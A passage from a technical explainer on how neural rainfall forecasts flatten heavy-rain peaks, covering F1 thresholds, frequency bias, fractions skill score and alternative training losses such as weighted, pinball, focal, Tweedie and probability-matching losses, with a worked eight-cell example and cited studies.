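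F1 = 2*H* / (*W* + *O*).

One more warning, with probability *p* of coming true, adds 2*p* to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. It therefore raises F1 if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, or equivalently if *p* is greater than F1/2.

To maximize F1, a forecaster can forecast events in order from most to least likely, stopping when the probability falls to half of the F1 achieved so far. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this rule for calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gets the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

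Under this rule, the best cut-off is never above 50%, because F1 cannot exceed 1, and it is much lower for events that are hard to predict. The cut-off also depends on all the other cases in the dataset. If most of them have a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3, and maximizing it means warning only of events with a probability of at least 1/3. If the highest probability in the dataset is 10%, maximizing F1 means warning of events with a 10% chance.

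If the forecaster has no information, and so gives every case the same probability, the best strategy for F1 is to warn every time, however rare the event. Lipton and colleagues also prove this and consider the behaviour undesirable for rare events. In the eight-cell example, each cell has a probability of 0.125. This is above 0.111, which is half of the best F1, so a forecaster following the rule would warn in all eight.

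A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible rain amounts. If each cell gets either 40 mm/h or nothing, this average reaches 20 mm/h only where the storm has at least a 50% chance. Warning of 20 mm/h rain only where the forecast reaches 20 mm/h therefore sets a probability cut-off of 50%, which is right for accuracy but too strict for F1. The forecaster could raise F1 without retraining the network by issuing the warning wherever the forecast is at least 8 mm/h, which corresponds to a 20% chance of the storm.

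### F1 also falls because events are rare

F1 is nearly always lower for heavy rain than for light rain. It would be lower even if the model flattened nothing, so the drop does not measure how much the model flattens its peaks.

F1 can fall as events get rarer even when the correlation between forecasts and observations stays the same. In the earlier bell-curve example, that correlation is 0.7. Stretching the forecasts to the full observed spread makes them reach every level exactly as often as the observations do, so the frequency bias is 1 and precision, recall and F1 are equal. All three are 0.75 for events that happen half of the time, 0.47 for 1-in-10 events and 0.27 for 1-in-100 events.

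Without the stretching, the forecasts reach the 1-in-100 level 22 times less often than they should. Precision is 0.59, because a smoothed forecast usually reaches an extreme level only when the inputs give strong evidence for it. But recall is 0.03 and F1 is 0.05. The rarity of an event lowers both precision and recall, while regression toward the mean lowers recall and can raise precision.

The two sets of forecasts contain the same information, since one is a multiple of the other. Stretching raises F1 from 0.05 to 0.27 but doesn't make the model any better at telling dangerous days from harmless ones, so a higher F1 for heavy rain doesn't prove more skill.

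In this example, F1 is highest when the forecaster warns about 1.4 times as often as the event occurs, but it is only slightly higher than for an unbiased forecaster (0.272 versus 0.267). Warning far too often improves F1 only when the forecaster has almost no useful information, as in the eight-cell example.

Gilbert noticed in 1884 that an event's rarity affects its score. Calculated from the same four counts, the ratio of verification was 0.228 for Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.966 for his "no tornado" forecasts.

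A recent global dataset shows the same thing with real rain. PARDIG, developed at Google by Shalev, Rasp and colleagues (2026), uses a neural network to estimate how much rain is falling from satellite images and weather data. It isn't a forecast, so its errors don't come from looking ahead. The team compared hourly totals from PARDIG and the ERA5 reanalysis with gauge-corrected radar over the contiguous United States for 2016 to 2023. Frequency bias is recall divided by precision, so it can be calculated roughly from their rounded figures.

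| Threshold (mm/h) | PARDIG precision | PARDIG recall | PARDIG frequency bias | ERA5 precision | ERA5 recall | ERA5 frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.00 | below 0.1 |
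| 25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.00 | below 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.0 | – | 0.00 | 0 |

As rain gets heavier, PARDIG's precision and recall both fall from about 0.7 to 0.06, while its frequency bias stays close to 1. It produces about the right amount of very heavy rain but seldom in the right cell and hour. ERA5's recall falls much faster than its precision. It has too much light rain and, from 4 mm/h upward, too little heavy rain. F1 falls for both, so F1 alone would not show this difference.

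ERA5's rain is the output of a physical model, so its shortfall doesn't come from a training loss. Some of the shortfall is probably due to the grid, because averaging over cells about 25 km wide lowers any local peak. Frequency bias can show that heavy rain is missing, but it can't identify the cause.

PARDIG's good frequency bias is partly by design. Its network outputs a probability for each range of rain rates, and Shalev and colleagues choose a cut-off for each rate so that the final map has heavy rain about as often as the satellite radar data they trained it on. A cut-off of 50% would have given the median, which has too little rain. They use 32% at 1 mm/h, 22% at 15 mm/h and 16% from 25 mm/h upward. These are not far from the cut-offs given by the F1 rule, which are half of PARDIG's F1 against the US radar, or 32%, 17% and 11% at 1, 15 and 25 mm/h. The comparison is loose, since the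 cut-offs apply to momentary rain rates and the F1 scores to hourly totals.

The tuning doesn't carry over everywhere. PARDIG has a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.05 against European radar at 25 mm/h, so it produces such rain only about a third as often as the radar records it. Its score is lower both because such rain is rare and because PARDIG under-estimates it.

Some scores, such as the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), don't automatically shrink toward zero as events become rarer. SEDI uses logarithms to combine recall with the share of non-events wrongly forecast as events. Its stability makes it easier to compare skill at different thresholds. PARDIG's SEDI, for example, stays above 0.55 up to 25 mm/h. The frequency bias is still needed to tell whether a model produces too little heavy rain.

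### What nowcasting papers measure

Many researchers compute their scores at low rain-rate thresholds. Lebedev, Ivashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Precipitation Nowcasting with Satellite Imagery*, used F1 at 0.08, 0.5 and 2.5 mm/h to evaluate the system behind the rain map of the Russian company Yandex. They label 2.5 mm/h "heavy rain". Bouget and colleagues also used F1, at 0.1, 1 and 2.5 mm/h. Good scores at these thresholds show that a model can predict where it will rain, but are little evidence of how well it predicts cloudbursts.

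Bouget and colleagues' network outputs the probability of exceeding each threshold, and they forecast an event wherever that probability reaches 0.5. If the probabilities were calibrated, the best cut-off for F1 would be below 0.5 unless the forecasts were perfect. But they repeated the rainier examples during training, which tends to raise the probabilities, so an output of 0.5 may correspond to a real chance below 50%.

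Other papers use much higher thresholds. *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* (Das, Posch and colleagues, 2024) tested NowcastNet, a generative network that incorporates equations for how rain moves, on 30 heavy-rain events in the Tennessee Valley. The paper reported recall, false alarm ratio, CSI, F1, the Heidke score and a version of CSI that subtracts hits due to chance, at thresholds of 0.1, 16 and 32 mm/h. Above 16 mm/h, NowcastNet had a median CSI of 0.30, against 0.04 for HRRR, the physical model that US river managers use.

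The gap is large, but all 30 events had extreme rain, so a model that forecasts heavy rain too often had fewer chances to raise false alarms than it would over a whole year. NowcastNet did overestimate rain at two and three hours ahead, and its scores for heavy rain at those lead times were barely above the worst possible. HRRR had the lower root-mean-square error at both lead times.

A threshold of 0.5 mm/h can by itself reverse the ranking of models. *Integrating Weather Station Data and Radar for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Shi, Cornelissen and Mehrkanoon, 2025) compares four forecasts of rain over the Netherlands 30 minutes ahead. Three come from networks trained on squared error. One network uses radar alone, SmaAt-fUsion adds measurements from 22 weather stations deep inside the network, and SmaAt-Krige-GNet first interpolates the station data into smooth maps. The fourth forecast, persistence,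 repeats the latest radar image. The table gives the F1 score of each forecast.

| Forecast | 0.5 mm/h | 10 mm/h | 20 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.678 | 0.117 | 0.034 |
| Radar-only network | 0.763 | 0.145 | 0.047 |
| SmaAt-fUsion | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.053 |
| SmaAt-Krige-GNet | 0.781 | 0.053 | 0.030 |

SmaAt-Krige-GNet is the best of the four at 0.5 mm/h and has the lowest mean squared error. At 10 and 20 mm/h it is the worst, behind even the persistence forecast, which leaves the rain where it is. Shi, Cornelissen and Mehrkanoon think the smooth station maps make its output too smooth.

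The scores reported for SmaAt-Krige-GNet don't include frequency bias, but they allow an estimate of it. For rare events, the Matthews score is close to the square root of precision times recall. At 10 mm/h the network has a Matthews score of 0.091 and an F1 of 0.053, which together imply that one of precision and recall is about 0.3 and the other about 0.03. If the smoothing explanation is right, recall is the lower one, and the network forecasts such rain only about a tenth as often as it occurs, which the scores at 0.5 mm/h don't show.

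### Scoring neighbourhoods instead of cells

Every score so far compares the maps cell by cell, so a storm forecast even one cell out of place incurs the double penalty of a false alarm plus a miss.

Finley's critics faced this problem too. One of them, H. A. Hazen, objected that the verification ignored how far outside a district a tornado had struck, and proposed giving partial credit by distance. Murphy recounts that another critic, Curtis, rescored the tornado forecasts for June 1885 so that neighbouring districts also counted. This raised Gilbert's ratio from 0.21 to 0.40.

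The modern version is the fractions skill score (FSS), which Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean introduced in 2008. Instead of asking whether each cell matches, it compares the share of cells above the threshold within a window around each point. If *f* is this share in the forecast and *o* the share in the observations, then

FSS = 1 − [average of (*f* − *o*)²] / [average of (*f*² + *o*²)].

A score of 1 means the shares agree in every window, and a score of 0 means forecast and observed events never fall in the same window.

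With a window of one cell, *f* and *o* can only be 0 or 1. The squared differences then add up to the number of false alarms and misses, *A* + *M*, and the denominator is 2*H* + *A* + *M*, so FSS equals 2*H* / (2*H* + *A* + *M*), which is F1. FSS therefore extends F1 with an adjustable tolerance for distance.

In the eight-cell example, the guessed storm's FSS rises from 0.125 with a one-cell window to a perfect 1 when the window covers all eight cells, because the forecast and observed maps then both have one heavy cell in eight. Forecasting 20 mm/h everywhere raises the score only from 0.22 to 0.25 over the same change. The blurred forecast has no cell that reaches 20 mm/h, so it scores zero however wide the window is. With the eight-cell window, FSS ranks the realistic guessed storm above the other two forecasts, as a forecaster probably would.

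The cure is only partial, because someone has to choose the window. With a wide one, a storm at the wrong end counts as much as one next door. When the window covers the whole map, location drops out altogether and the score depends only on the frequency bias *B*:

FSS = 2*B* / (1 + *B*²).

A model that scattered the right number of heavy cells at random would then score 1. Researchers therefore usually report FSS for several window sizes, and many take a value of about 0.5 as a rough sign of useful skill.

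Shalev and colleagues used FSS to check whether misplaced storms could explain why older rainfall datasets score so badly for heavy rain. At 25 mm/h over the United States, F1 is about 0.22 for PARDIG, 0.05 for MSWEP, which blends satellite, gauge and reanalysis data, and 0.03 for IMERG, NASA's satellite product. With FSS windows about 100 km wide, the scores rise to 0.51, 0.26 and 0.13. The gap remains, so small position errors can't fully explain it. MSWEP and IMERG also have rain this heavy only about a fifth as often as the radar does, and widening the window doesn't make up for the missing rain.

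## First view: the training loss is to blame

Squared error penalizes a forecast that is 20 mm too low as much as one that is 20 mm too high, and it penalizes a 20 mm error equally on a damp afternoon and in a flood. Few people who issue flood warnings would weight errors this way. Researchers who blame the training loss therefore want to replace it before changing anything else, which takes little work because the network and the data can stay as they are.

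Hunt argues that squared error implicitly assumes a bell curve, which fits rain poorly. A bell curve extends below zero, so a network can predict negative rain, which researchers then have to correct. The curve gives no extra probability to exactly zero, the most common value. Its width also stays the same at every rain rate, although heavy rain varies far more than drizzle. Hunt finds that researchers still rarely use other losses.

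A second argument, that dry pixels far outnumber stormy ones (by about 215 to 1 in the Hong Kong radar archive), is weaker than it looks. The imbalance matters mainly because it leaves the network few storms to learn from. Adding more dry days with different inputs doesn't change the conditional mean for a given input, which depends only on what could follow that input. Squared error also weights large misses heavily, so missing a 40 mm/h storm entirely adds as much to the loss as 1,600 errors of 1 mm/h.

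Some of the proposed replacement losses change what the network learns to predict, so that even a perfect network would forecast more heavy rain. Others are still minimized by the conditional mean, so they can only help an imperfect network get closer to it. Hunt's own proposal, the Tweedie deviance, is of the second kind.

### Weighting errors by how hard it rained

The simplest remedy multiplies each squared error by a weight that grows with the observed rain. In the Hong Kong benchmark of Shi and colleagues (2017), an error counted once where less than 2 mm/h fell, twice from 2 to 5 mm/h, five times from 5 to 10, ten times from 10 to 30, and thirty times from 30 mm/h upward. The weight can also be inversely proportional to how often each amount occurs.

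To see what such a network predicts, write *w*(*Y*) for the weight. A forecast *c* has the expected loss E[*w*(*Y*)(*Y* − *c*)²], and the slope of this loss with respect to *c* is

2 × (*c* × E[*w*(*Y*)] − E[*w*(*Y*) *Y*]).

The slope is zero, and the loss lowest, at

*c* = E[*w*(*Y*) *Y*] / E[*w*(*Y*)].

This is a weighted mean. In the eight-cell example, each cell has one stormy outcome of 40 mm/h and seven dry ones. If the storm has a weight of 7 and dry outcomes a weight of 1, the best forecast is

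(7 × 40 + 7 × 0) / (7 + 7) = 20 mm/h

in every cell, instead of 5. A weight of 7 is also what inverse frequency gives here, because there are seven dry outcomes for each stormy one. The Hong Kong weights would go further. They give a 40 mm/h storm a weight of 30, which raises the forecast to 32 mm/h in all eight cells.

The blurred forecast now reaches the 20 mm/h warning level, but it is still the same in all eight cells. Its total is 160 mm/h, when only 40 mm/h will fall.

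Giving storms a weight of 7 has the same effect as putting seven copies of each storm into the training data. The network then learns the correct average for a climate with many more storms than the real one. Its predictions are too high when the input leaves the rain rate uncertain, and the error is largest when the uncertainty is greatest. If the input fully determines the rate, at 40 mm/h for example, the weighting does no harm because the average is 40 mm/h whatever the weight.

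For the same reason, the weight has to depend on the rain that fell. If researchers instead give more weight to stormy-looking inputs, such as very humid air, the weight is the same for every outcome of a given input and cancels out of the formula. The network may learn more about humid days, but its best forecast for them is still the ordinary conditional mean.

*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021) dispenses with intensity bins and, for its comparison U-Net, weights the loss directly by the rain rate. The weight stops growing at 24 mm/h, because errors in the radar signal turn into larger errors in rain at high rates. The formula shows why such weights need care. With squared error and a weight strictly proportional to rain, the best forecast is

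E[*Y*²] / E[*Y*] = mean + variance / mean.

In the eight-cell example this is 5 + 175/5, or 40 mm/h everywhere. The dry outcomes have lost all their influence.

Tests on real storms roughly match the formula. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Models for Nowcasting and Short‐Term Forecasting of Precipitation*, trained the same networks with several losses on 5,088 storm events from 2016 to 2018 and tested them on 1,872 events from 2019 and 2020. Each network used an hour of maps to predict the next hour of liquid water in the clouds, a stand-in for rain. Weighted squared error gave the highest recall, but also the most false alarms, the largest root-mean-square error and clearly too many heavy cells. Plain squared error gave the fewest false alarms and the smallest root-mean-square error, but far too few heavy cells. For heavy rain, the weighted version had a slightly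 higher CSI.

Weights are still common in 2026, usually as one part of a larger loss. *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* combines a squared error that gives larger weights to moderate and strong radar echoes, a measure of how similar the forecast and observed maps are in brightness, contrast and structure, and a term for skill at rain thresholds. *CorrectCast* (2026), a method for correcting radar nowcasts, adds a weighted yes-or-no loss for heavy rain and a penalty for too little or too much detail at each scale. The best forecast under such a mixture is no longer something simple like the weighted mean. It depends on how much the researchers choose to make each part count.

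### Charging more for forecasts that are too low

A loss can also distinguish between errors by their direction. The pinball loss does so with a single number *q* between 0 and 1:

loss = *q* × (*Y* − *c*) if the forecast is too low,

loss = (1 − *q*) × (*c* − *Y*) if it is too high.

With *q* = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so it penalizes underestimation and overestimation equally. With *q* = 0.9, it penalizes a millimetre of underestimation nine times as much as a millimetre of overestimation.

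As with absolute error, the loss is lowest where raising the forecast slightly costs as much as it saves:

(1 − *q*) × P(*Y* ≤ *c*) = *q* × P(*Y* > *c*),

which means P(*Y* ≤ *c*) = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the conditional quantile, the value that the rain stays at or below with probability *q*. For *q* = 0.9, the rain should exceed the forecast one time in ten.

In the eight-cell example, each cell has a 0.875 probability of staying dry. Any *q* below 0.875 gives a forecast of no rain, and any *q* above it gives 40 mm/h in all eight cells. For the model to forecast a storm with a one-in-eight chance, the loss must penalize underestimates more than seven times as heavily as overestimates. This ratio must generally exceed the odds against the event, so a cloudburst with a 1% chance needs a ratio above 99.

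Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon tested the pinball loss on radar maps of the Netherlands. Their network uses the last 90 minutes of rain to predict the next hour, and for each time it outputs three maps: the median, the 0.9 quantile and the 0.95 quantile. Training compares all three with the same observed map but penalises their errors differently. They trained the network on data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019, using only cases with rain over at least half of the final map.

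The same network trained with squared error detected 7% of the pixels that reached 10 mm/h, while the 0.9-quantile map detected 46%. The reported recall and false alarm ratio imply that the squared-error network forecast such rain about 0.3 times as often as it occurred, and the 0.9-quantile map about 2.2 times as often.

This excess is expected, because a 0.9 quantile is meant to be higher than the rain nine times out of ten. But the quantile map doesn't forecast the rain across all cells at once. Each cell shows its own nearly-worst case, and these will not all happen together. Adding up the cells' values to estimate how much water will reach a river would give far too much.

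A milder asymmetric loss comes from Doury and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024 for downscaling. In October 2026, Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta used it over West Africa in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*. For each place and day, the loss is

|*Y* − *c*| + *G*(*Y*)² × max(0, *Y* − *c*).

The second term applies only to underestimates. *G*(*Y*) measures how unusual the observed rain was for that place, on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive amounts, fitted to the local wet days. For a typical wet day, *G* is 0.5, so the loss penalizes each millimetre of underestimation 1.25 times as much as a millimetre of overestimation. For the most extreme rain, it penalizes underestimation almost twice as much.

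The limit of two is the problem. Write *g* for the average of *G*² over the outcomes above the forecast. The best forecast then satisfies

P(*Y* ≤ *c*) = (1 + *g*) × P(*Y* > *c*).

Since *g* lies between 0 and 1, the chance of rain above the best forecast must be between one third and one half, which puts that forecast between the median and the two-thirds quantile. Where the chance of rain is below one third, the best forecast is zero, however heavy the rain could be. A storm with a one-in-eight chance of hitting each cell would be forecast only if the loss penalized under-prediction at least seven times as much as over-prediction. With this loss, the best forecast is therefore dry in all eight cells, whereas with squared error it would be 5 mm/h in each.

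The West African results fit this view. Sagna and colleagues trained U-Nets on the rainy seasons of 2000 to 2018 to estimate daily satellite rainfall on a grid of about 11 km from larger-scale weather data. Over the 612 test days from 2021 to 2024, the main network underestimated rainfall by an average of 0.85 mm a day, compared with an observed mean of 4.17 mm. It predicted about the right number of days above 1 mm, but only 0.4% of its values exceeded 50 mm, compared with 1.1% of the observations. Its 99th percentile was 71% of the observed one. Adding ERA5's own rainfall to the inputs raised that to 76%.

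The shortfall in the average suggests that the networks did not give the exact conditional mean, which would have no such bias. Sagna and colleagues also attribute the dryness to the loss. All their deterministic networks used this loss, so the experiment can't show whether squared error would have done better or worse with heavy rain. The same paper reports that González-Abad and Gutiérrez compared several deterministic losses over Spain and found this one the best for heavy precipitation, although it still underestimated the largest extremes.

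### Sorting rain into classes

A network can also choose among ranges of rain instead of predicting an amount. Rahimi, Ravirathinam and colleagues (2023), in *Global Precipitation Nowcasting of Integrated Multi-satellitE Retrievals for GPM*, divided rain rates into ten classes, with the lowest below 0.1 mm/h and the highest above 32 mm/h. For each pixel, their network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every class, and these add up to 1. They trained it with focal loss, a method from image recognition. If the observed rain falls in class *k* and the network gave that class the value *p*, the loss is

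−α × (1 − *p*)^γ × log *p*,

where α is a weight for class *k*, larger for rarer classes. The factor (1 − *p*)^γ reduces the loss for easy cases. With γ = 2, which they used, it is 0.01 when the network gave the correct class 90% and 0.81 when it gave it 10%. Dry pixels that the network already classifies with confidence therefore have little further influence on training.

Without the focal factor and the weights, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and an ideal network would output the true probability of each class. The weights multiply each class's probability by its α before the outputs are rescaled to add up to 1. The focal factor also pulls the outputs away from 0 and 1. For example, with two equally weighted classes, γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.125, the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs about 0.33. Anyone using the outputs as probabilities of heavy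 rain would need to correct them first.

The network gives its highest output to the class with the largest product of chance and weight. If each class's weight is the inverse of its usual frequency, this is the class whose chance has risen by the largest factor above normal. Suppose a cloudburst normally happens in 0.1% of cases and now has a 2% chance, twenty times the usual figure. If no other class's chance has risen by as large a factor, the network forecasts the cloudburst, although it will be wrong in 98% of such cases.

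Such a rule should find more heavy rain and give more false alarms, and it did both when Rahimi and colleagues tested it. They trained the same design with squared error and with focal loss on global satellite data, then tested both versions on 15,000 samples from April 2022 to March 2023. Thirty minutes ahead, the focal version had a higher CSI than the squared-error version at 8 mm/h (0.47 against 0.39) but a lower one at 1 mm/h (0.58 against 0.65). Its recall was higher (0.75 against 0.69) and its precision lower (0.76 against 0.83). In a test on Hurricane Ian, it preserved the extremes better at longer lead times but made the storm too large.

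Classes also lose information about the heaviest rain. A network whose highest class begins at 32 mm/h can't distinguish a 35 mm/h downpour from a 100 mm/h one.

### The Tweedie deviance

Hunt would rather keep predicting an amount and choose a loss whose statistical assumptions suit rain. His candidate is the Tweedie family of distributions, in which the variance is proportional to a power of the mean:

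variance = φ × mean^*p*.

The constant φ sets the overall spread, and the power *p* determines the shape. At *p* = 0 the variance doesn't depend on the mean, which gives the bell curve. *p* = 1 gives the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, and *p* = 2 gives the gamma distribution. Between 1 and 2, the distribution describes the total rain from a random number of showers, each bringing a random amount. The number of showers can be zero, so a dry spell has a nonzero probability.

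To estimate *p*, Hunt divided rainfall records into blocks of time and measured how fast the variance grew with the mean. Five-minute gauge totals in Reading, England, gave 1.18. Daily ERA5 totals gave 1.63 at Kolkata and 1.85 at Beijing, and monthly totals gave values close to 2. All of these are far from zero, the value for a bell curve. *p* changes with the place and the length of the measuring interval, so researchers have to estimate it for each task.

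The Tweedie deviance turns this into a loss. For *p* other than 1 or 2, it is

2 × [ *Y*^(2−*p*) / ((1−*p*)(2−*p*)) − *Y* *c*^(1−*p*) / (1−*p*) + *c*^(2−*p*) / (2−*p*) ].

With *p* = 0 this is the squared error. The formula looks forbidding, but its slope with respect to the forecast is short:

2 × (*c* − *Y*) / *c*^*p*.

The slope, averaged over everything that could follow the input, is 2 × (*c* − *m*) / *c*^*p*, where *m* is the conditional mean. It is negative when the forecast is below *m* and positive when the forecast is above it, so the best forecast is *m*, whatever the value of *p*. A perfect network trained with the Tweedie deviance would forecast 5 mm/h in all eight cells, as it would with squared error.

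The Tweedie deviance therefore can't remove the flattening that comes from uncertainty. It may still help a real network, which has limited data and never reaches the ideal. Its slope equals the slope of squared error, divided by *c*^*p*, so errors count for less where the forecast is high and the rain is naturally more variable. Statisticians often give noisier observations less weight because this makes the estimate of the mean more precise.

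This is hard to reconcile with Hunt's complaint that squared error penalises failures on heavy rain too little. With *p* = 1.5, the Tweedie deviance penalises forecasting half the rain in a 40 mm storm 10 times as much as forecasting half the rain in a 0.4 mm shower. Squared error penalises it 10,000 times as much, so the Tweedie deviance makes storms less dominant in training. But it does penalise underestimates more than overestimates of the same size. The penalty for forecasting 20 mm when 40 mm falls is 1.4 times the penalty for forecasting 40 mm when 20 mm falls.

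Hunt tested the loss on two tasks over a single month, August 2018. In the Beijing downscaling example, recall above the 99th percentile rose from 0.504 with root-mean-square error to 0.602 with the Tweedie deviance. The other scores hardly changed. The average error where it rained was 0.415 with one loss and 0.410 with the other, and both versions identified about 96% of dry pixels.

The large gain in recall is weak evidence about flattened peaks. The Beijing model starts from random noise and cleans it step by step into a detailed rain map, so its output isn't simply a conditional mean. The baseline was trained on the square root of the mean squared error. If the root was taken batch by batch, as is usual, batches with large errors had less influence than they would with plain squared error, which could explain some of the lost recall. Recall also doesn't show how many false alarms came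 with the extra hits.

The nowcasts for Kolkata are a more direct test, because the network there is an ordinary ConvLSTM that predicts one map. It learned to forecast satellite rainfall half an hour ahead, and its forecasts were fed back in as input to predict later steps. Compared with the squared-error version, the Tweedie version lowered the average error on wet pixels by 2% at the first step, from 0.452 to 0.444 mm, and by 16% at the fourth step, two hours ahead. By then, the squared-error version was putting rain on 30% of the dry pixels and the Tweedie version on 21%. The benefit grew because each step started from a slightly better map. But in the heaviest of the three cases that Hunt shows, the two versions were about equally good.

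A network that gets closer to the conditional mean should produce less drizzle and smaller errors, but that may not be enough for a forecaster who cares about cloudbursts. *Regional climate projections using a deep-learning–based model-ranking and downscaling framework* (2025) suggests a loss that combines the Tweedie distribution with a score for whole forecast distributions and gives extra weight to the wettest 1% of wet-day amounts. The Tweedie deviance alone still targets the conditional mean, but the extra weight would change that target.

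### Comparing ranked values instead of matching cells

All the losses so far compare each forecast cell with the same cell in the observations, so a storm in the wrong place still incurs the double penalty. Cao and colleagues add a term that ignores position. They sort the values in the forecast map from wettest to driest, do the same for the observed map, and compare the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The full loss is

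mean squared error + ω × mean squared error of the sorted values,

where ω sets how much the sorted term counts. They call it a probability-matching loss, after an older method for restoring the intensities that averaging an ensemble removes. An earlier version, in Cao, Chen and Feng (2025), *Improving Extreme Precipitation Prediction Accuracy*, had the plainer name Sort Loss.

In the eight-cell example, the sorted observations are always one value of 40 and seven zeros, wherever the storm hits. The forecast with the lowest expected loss has one wet cell with

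(5 + 40ω) / (1 + ω) mm/h

and 5 / (1 + ω) mm/h in each of the others. With ω = 0 this is the familiar blur. With ω = 1 the wet cell gets 22.5 mm/h and the others 2.5. With ω = 10, the value that Cao and colleagues chose, it gets 36.8 mm/h and the others about 0.5. The total is 40 mm/h every time. Unlike weighting, this restores the storm without adding water.

But the choice of cell is arbitrary, and wrong seven times out of eight. The expected squared error, summed over the cells, rises from 1,400 to about 2,560. The sorted term makes the network produce a realistic map, which is useful to forecasters only if they remember that the position of the heavy rain is partly a guess.

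With ranking, uncertainty about where a storm will be no longer flattens its predicted peak, but uncertainty about how strong it will be still does. If the storm is equally likely to bring 20 or 60 mm/h, the best value for the top rank is their mean, 40 mm/h. If there is only a 10% chance that a 40 mm/h storm forms anywhere, the sorted term pulls the peak toward 4 mm/h.

On the storm events described above, the probability-matching loss gave the frequency bias closest to 1 at light, moderate and heavy levels. Its recall and false alarms were between those of plain and weighted squared error. For heavy rain, its CSI was about the same as with weighted squared error and slightly better than with plain squared error. Its root-mean-square error was only slightly higher than that of plain squared error. This increase was much smaller than in the eight-cell example, presumably because a storm's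 position within the next hour can be predicted far better than by chance. Results were similar for forecasts up to 12 hours ahead over China.

These gains depend on ω, which Cao and colleagues chose using CSI and frequency bias, two of the scores they then use to compare the losses. When they raised it to 100, the maps had more realistic detail but heavy rain appeared in the wrong places. Even with the sorted term, all the networks had too little variation at scales below about 500 km. Cao and colleagues also warn of distortions when a map contains several separate storms. The sorting covers the whole map, so extra rain in one storm can make up for rain missing from another. They suggest ranking values within smaller areas instead.

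Adversarial training pursues a similar aim with a second network that learns to spot unrealistic maps.

### Learning a physical model's error instead of the rain

Another strategy changes the quantity that goes into the loss. A network can start from a physical model's rainfall forecast and learn to predict its error. Subtracting the predicted error from the forecast gives the corrected rainfall.

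Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Bias-targeted deep learning enhances short-range heavy rainfall forecasts*. They found that the errors of ECMWF's forecasts in heavy-rain events roughly follow a bell curve. Because errors can be negative or positive, a network trained to predict them avoids a target that stops at zero and has one long tail. This answers Hunt's objection by keeping the loss and changing the target to suit it.

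The proof for squared error also applies here and shows that the ideal forecast doesn't change. Let *F* be the physical forecast, which is one of the network's inputs. The best prediction of the error *F* − *Y* is then *F* − *m*, and subtracting this from *F* leaves *m*, the conditional mean.

An imperfect network's forecasts depend on whether it is trained to predict the rain itself or the error in a physical forecast. A network that has learned little from its inputs predicts something close to the average of its target. For rain, that average is light rain everywhere, whereas for the error it is a small correction that leaves the physical forecast and its peaks nearly unchanged. The small correction is the better default, which can matter a great deal when training data are scarce. For the day-ahead model over the Yangtze River Delta, Tang and colleagues had only 500 to 600 training forecasts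 for each daily starting time, each divided into eight three-hour steps.

One U-Net was trained on rain and another on the error, both using data from 2019 to 2024. Both were tested on data from January to October 2025. The table gives their results for daily rainfall of at least 50 mm, forecast 36 hours ahead.

| Forecast | CSI | Frequency bias | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical model | 0.194 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
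| U-Net trained on rain | 0.131 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| U-Net trained on the error | 0.237 | 1.23 | 0.65 |

The network trained on rain was meant to improve ECMWF's forecast, but it removed most of the heavy rain and lowered the CSI. The network trained on the error raised the CSI by 22%. The improvement exceeded 21% in four of the five regions of China that Tang and colleagues studied.

The advantage is in heavy rain. At 25 mm a day, the two networks had almost the same CSI (0.339 for the one trained on rain and 0.333 for the one trained on the error), but the network trained on the error predicted such rain 1.5 times as often as it occurred. In the 20 largest heavy-rain events of the test, as listed by Tang and colleagues, it beat ECMWF in 15 and beat the network trained on rain in 18. But they chose these events by how much heavy rain fell, which favours any model that forecasts more of it.

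Researchers can also change the target and the loss together. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* (2025) trains networks to predict either the change in radar rainfall or the error of the physical model HRRR. About 75% of the pixels in its data are dry, so most targets are close to zero. Its loss therefore includes an absolute error with larger weights for heavier rain, which brings back the need to choose weights.

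### What each remedy predicts and costs

The table gives the best possible forecast under each loss, first in general and then for the eight-cell storm. A real network will only approximate that forecast.

| Loss or strategy | Quantity predicted | Eight-cell forecast | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Conditional mean | 5 mm/h in every cell | Too little heavy rain and too much light rain |
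| Squared error with weight 7 on the storm | Weighted mean, E[*wY*] / E[*w*] | 20 mm/h in every cell | Too much rain in total, more false alarms, weights to tune |
| Pinball loss, *q* = 0.9 | 0.9 quantile | 40 mm/h in every cell | Not a realistic rain map, and totals are far too high |
| Asymmetric loss of Doury and colleagues | A value between the median and the two-thirds quantile | No rain | Too dry on average, and unlikely storms disappear |
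| Focal loss with inverse-frequency weights | Distorted class probabilities | A tie between "dry" and "storm" | Lower precision, worse scores for light rain, no detail above the top class |
| Tweedie deviance | Conditional mean | 5 mm/h in every cell | Same flattening from uncertainty as squared error, and *p* to estimate |
| Probability-matching loss, ω = 10 | A map with realistic ranked values | 37 mm/h in one arbitrary cell, 0.5 in the others | Higher squared error, and misplaced storms if ω is too large |
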